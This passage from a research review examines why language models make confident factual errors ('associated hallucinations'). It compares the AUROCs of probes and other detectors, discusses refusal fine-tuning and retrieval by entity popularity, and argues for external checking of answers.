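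As a result, unassociated errors form their own cluster, while associated errors are scattered among the correct answers. The model's output probabilities are likewise concentrated on a few tokens for correct answers and associated errors, but spread over many for unassociated errors.

The mix of answers also changes with the subject's popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. These are LLaMA's results for the least and most popular of three groups of subjects.

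| | Least viewed people | Most viewed people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucinations | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 94% | 34% |

Associated errors rise roughly in step with correct answers, as one would expect if both come from the same process. But even among the most viewed people, unassociated errors are more than twice as common as associated ones, so many wrong facts about famous people may be guesses.

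### How well detectors work

The researchers tested six ways to detect errors. Three were probes, each trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors. The other three used the probability of the answer, the subject's page views, and the agreement among five sampled answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
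| Activation at the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the end of the prompt to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Mistral's results were similar, with 0.63 and 0.92 for the probe at the end of the prompt.

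The best score for associated errors was 0.69 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), which is clearly above chance but too low to be much practical use. At a middle setting, this probe caught 60 per cent of associated errors but also flagged 32 per cent of correct answers. Among the most viewed people, there are 14 associated errors for every 52 correct answers, so at those rates the probe would flag about 8 of the errors and 17 of the correct answers.

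The high scores for unassociated errors also warrant some caution. Page views alone reach 0.87, so much of the probes' success may come from distinguishing obscure people from famous ones. Unassociated errors about famous people might be harder to detect, and only a test restricted to famous people could settle this.

### What the sorting rule builds in

By definition, associated errors depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so unsurprisingly they resemble correct answers in how information flows from the subject. Cheang and colleagues accept this for their attention results, but reply that they also corrupted the activations at the subject's tokens and at the end of the prompt, which the sorting rule does not use. Both interventions strongly affected correct answers and associated errors alike.

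This is only a partial answer. Information about the subject can reach the end of the prompt only through attention, so if blocking that attention changes an answer, corrupting the subject's activations will usually change it too. The page views and the size of the activations are better evidence, because the rule does not refer to either.

The rule also affects the detection scores. Suppose that right and wrong answers depended on the subject to exactly the same extent, and that half of each fell above the cut-off. A detector that treated low dependence as a sign of error would then have these AUROCs:

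unassociated errors: ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

associated errors: ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 0.25

Half of the correct answers lie above the cut-off, so they always depend on the subject more than an unassociated error does. The other half depend on it more than an unassociated error does only half of the time. The reverse is true for associated errors. The sorting would therefore produce a large gap in the scores even if the detector could not tell right answers from wrong ones overall.

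Part of the 0.69 could come from the same source. A trained probe can learn to treat unusually high dependence as a sign of error, and in this example that would give it an AUROC of 0.75 without any information about whether an answer is true.

Yet the real probes did no better than 0.69. If the activations had contained a separate signal of truth that the probes could read, the sorting rule would not have stopped them from using it. The circularity therefore weakens the comparison of mechanisms more than it weakens the finding that associated errors are hard to detect.

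Wang and colleagues also support that finding, though they did not sort errors by attention. In their experiments with invented people, detectors based on output probabilities, attention and probes all became much less accurate as the link between surnames and facts grew stronger. The same happened when they continued training an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the invented biographies. Their test included people who were absent from the training data, so some of these errors are guesses from a familiar surname rather than wrong-attribute recall.

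They found a similar pattern for real entities when they tested detectors on the SimpleQA answers of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Detection became less accurate as the overlap in Wikipedia articles between question and answer increased, and most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap, out of five.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a simplified type of model will, if it generalizes well, rely on such correlations and be confident where they mislead it. A model that only memorized its training examples would make easily detected errors, but it could hardly generalize.

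### Reading the answer as well as the question

Cheang and colleagues' probes read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced an answer. Orgad and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that probes work better at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct was 0.85 at these tokens and 0.76 at the end of the question. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 0.83 and 0.77. However, much of this information is also available in the output. For Llama, the model's lowest score for any token in the answer gave an AUROC of 0.79 without a probe.

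In another test, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including those where Mistral usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once.

That result is harder to dismiss than a high AUROC over many questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains that a probe comparing answers to different questions can do well just by recognising hard questions, which doesn't help it compare two answers to the same question. The paper studied reasoning tasks in looped models, which run their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Once the researchers had accounted for difficulty, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little across questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same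 question.

A probe can also pick up clues from the visible text of an answer. To exclude such clues, Villuri and colleagues built a task in which an ant moves around a grid and a model judges a statement about where it ends up. On short paths, the probe reached 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's output scores. On paths too long for the model to follow, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54. So activations can contain information about correctness that the output lacks, at least when the model has done part of the necessary computation. This result may not carry over to recalling a birthplace, which is a different kind of task.

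*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states predicted whether an answer was correct only 2.4 percentage points better than features of the prompt alone, a difference within the noise. They predicted whether a model would refuse or make something up 7.4 points better. According to the paper, activations must encode a refusal because it is the model's own decision, but they need not encode correctness, which depends on the world. This reasoning is less convincing when the model has also stored the right fact, because its activations could then reflect a conflict between the right and wrong answers.

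### Is there a separate signal of truth?

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, argue that activations encode whether an answer is true, and that this signal comes from two sources. They trained probes on 12 models and four sets of questions, then blocked attention to the subject and relation in the question. If this changed the probe's prediction about the answer, they called the case question-anchored. Otherwise, they called it answer-anchored, meaning that the probe seemed to rely on the answer alone. In answer-anchored cases, the prediction hardly changed even when they removed the whole question.

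Question-anchored cases involved more popular entities, and the models answered them more accurately. So for well-known entities, the probe relies mostly on information flowing from the question. Cheang and colleagues found that this flow is equally strong in correct answers and associated errors.

To test whether this flow carries information about truth, Luo and colleagues took correctly answered questions and replaced the subject with one from a random other question. In question-anchored cases, the probe's prediction often changed. But a random subject seldom has any connection to the old answer. If South Carolina is replaced in a question about its capital, "Columbia" is both false and unrelated to the new subject. The prediction would therefore also change if the probe detected only a link between subject and answer. A better test would keep the link and make the answer false, for example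 by changing "Obama worked in Chicago" to "Obama was born in Chicago".

### Different mixes of errors

The reported scores still look hard to reconcile. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, Luo and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama-3-8B with an ordinary probe, and 0.92 and 0.94 with two improved methods. Cheang and colleagues got only 0.69 for associated errors in the same model.

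Most of this gap could come from the mix of errors. If w is the share of errors that are associated, a detector's overall score is an average of its scores for the two kinds:

AUROC = w × 0.69 + (1 − w) × 0.93

Associated errors make up 16 per cent of LLaMA's errors in Cheang and colleagues' data, which gives an overall score of 0.89. If half of the errors were associated, the score would be 0.81, close to the roughly 0.8 they report for a test with both kinds. These figures are approximate because Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, and the exact match with the PopQA score may be a coincidence. Still, the calculation shows that a detector can have a high overall score and miss many associated errors.

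Results from Orgad and colleagues support the same conclusion. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, sorted the responses by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to distinguish each type from all the others. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. This task is harder than telling right from wrong because the probe must also distinguish between types of error. A repeated answer also does not necessarily depend on the subject. Still, stable errors seem to produce weaker internal signals than unstable ones.

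Some benchmarks also count expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods and found that detectors flag openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors. Many detection scores are therefore a poor guide to confident errors. This does not explain the scores reported by Orgad and colleagues or Luo and colleagues, because both groups excluded refusals.

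The measurements therefore conflict less than the conclusions researchers draw from them. Cheang and colleagues' results are good evidence that signals available before the answer mostly reflect recall. They do not rule out a further signal at the answer tokens, and the experiment in which a probe chose among 30 answers suggests there is one. To find out whether that signal helps detect errors like "Chicago", researchers would need to compare it at the answer tokens of correct answers and associated errors about equally well-known people.

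In the closest existing test, Brzezinka compared right and wrong answers about famous athletes, also using activations from before the answer, and got inconsistent AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.93. In a larger test with 84 names, shuffling the labels gave a best score above about 0.72 to 0.74 in one trial out of 20. Several of the athlete scores are therefore no better than chance could produce, and Brzezinka warns against presenting a familiarity signal as an error detector for familiar entities.

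Comparing several answers to the same question may work better. In a follow-up, Brzezinka found that semantic entropy over five answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81 in four models. Most of the entities were obscure, however, so this score too combines errors about obscure and familiar entities. Among the famous athletes in the first study, average semantic entropy fell from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.26 in the largest. Larger models gave more consistent answers, even when the answer they repeated contained a false detail. This fits with the confident errors other models make despite having the right fact. The uncertainty feature in Gemma has not yet been tested on familiar entities alone.

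### Training a model to refuse

If the model's activity barely distinguishes associated errors from correct answers, it should also be hard to train the model to refuse only those errors. Cheang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 errors, replacing each wrong answer with a refusal, and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. They trained one version on unassociated errors and another on associated ones, then tested both on 200 new examples of each kind.

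After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82 per cent of the questions that had produced such errors. It also refused 28 per cent of the questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5 per cent of those it had previously answered correctly, so the training affected these two groups almost equally. After training on associated errors, the model refused only 33 per cent of the questions that had produced such errors and 23.5 per cent of those that had produced unassociated ones.

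Applying the first set of rates to all 12,293 of LLaMA's answers shows what such training would achieve.

| | Before training | Still answered after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | about 2,470 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | about 1,010 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | about 1,330 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 71% | 49% |

The model would make far fewer errors, but it would also give about 1,000 fewer correct answers. The share of errors that are associated would rise from 16 to 43 per cent. Users would get a more cautious model, but its remaining mistakes would be harder to detect on average.

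These results come from base models and four relations. A commercial chat model is trained much more extensively, which could teach it finer distinctions. Experiments by Wang and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, though only for small models. They trained models to answer "I don't know" about invented people who were absent from the training data. The more strongly surnames predicted facts, the less often the models refused when asked about other unknown people. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

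### Looking up only the unpopular entities

Another approach is to give the model a source for the facts it is likely to get wrong. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues set a popularity threshold for each relation and supplied additional text only for entities below it. A version of GPT-3 then answered 46.5 per cent of PopQA questions correctly, 5.3 per cent more than with any method that treated all questions alike. Supplying text for every question did worse, presumably because poor passages sometimes replaced facts the model would have recalled correctly. Small models needed additional text for nearly every question, and large models for far fewer.

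The method works because most errors concern obscure entities, but it misses errors about famous ones. Obama is above any sensible threshold, so the model would answer "Chicago" from memory without checking it. In Cheang and colleagues' data, page views had an AUROC of 0.48 for associated errors, no better than chance. If LLaMA looked up everyone except the most viewed group, it would still get 48 of every 100 answers about that group wrong, and 14 of those 48 would be associated errors. Larger models look up fewer facts, so they leave more of their answers unchecked.

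A system that uses confidence or a probe to decide which answers to look up has a similar weakness. It would catch most unassociated errors but miss many associated ones. To catch those, it also has to check confident answers about people the model knows well.

If every answer were checked against an external source, detecting an error would not depend on how the model produced it. A page that gives Obama's birthplace as Honolulu contradicts "Chicago" whether the model guessed that city or recalled it through a strong association. Cheang and colleagues recommend external checks but did not test them.

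Suppose a checker rejected 90 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. These rates are invented, and a real checker might do worse. Of 100 answers about the most viewed people, about 49 of the 52 correct ones and 5 of the 48 wrong ones would remain. The share of wrong answers would fall from 48 per cent to about 9 per cent of those remaining, and the checker would catch associated errors as often as the others.

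Mallen and colleagues tested supplying text before the model answers, which also differs from checking the answer afterwards. A checker can leave the model's answer alone when it finds no relevant page, so a failed search need not displace a correct fact. But it would need to search for every answer, including the many that were already right, and someone would have to decide what counts as a contradiction. It could also find a page that is wrong or is about someone else with the same name.

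Correcting an error can be harder than finding it. Kim and colleagues report that errors that no rephrasing fixes are the hardest to correct, even when the model is given external knowledge. A system that finds a contradiction may therefore do better to show the user the source, or withhold the answer, than to ask the model to try again.
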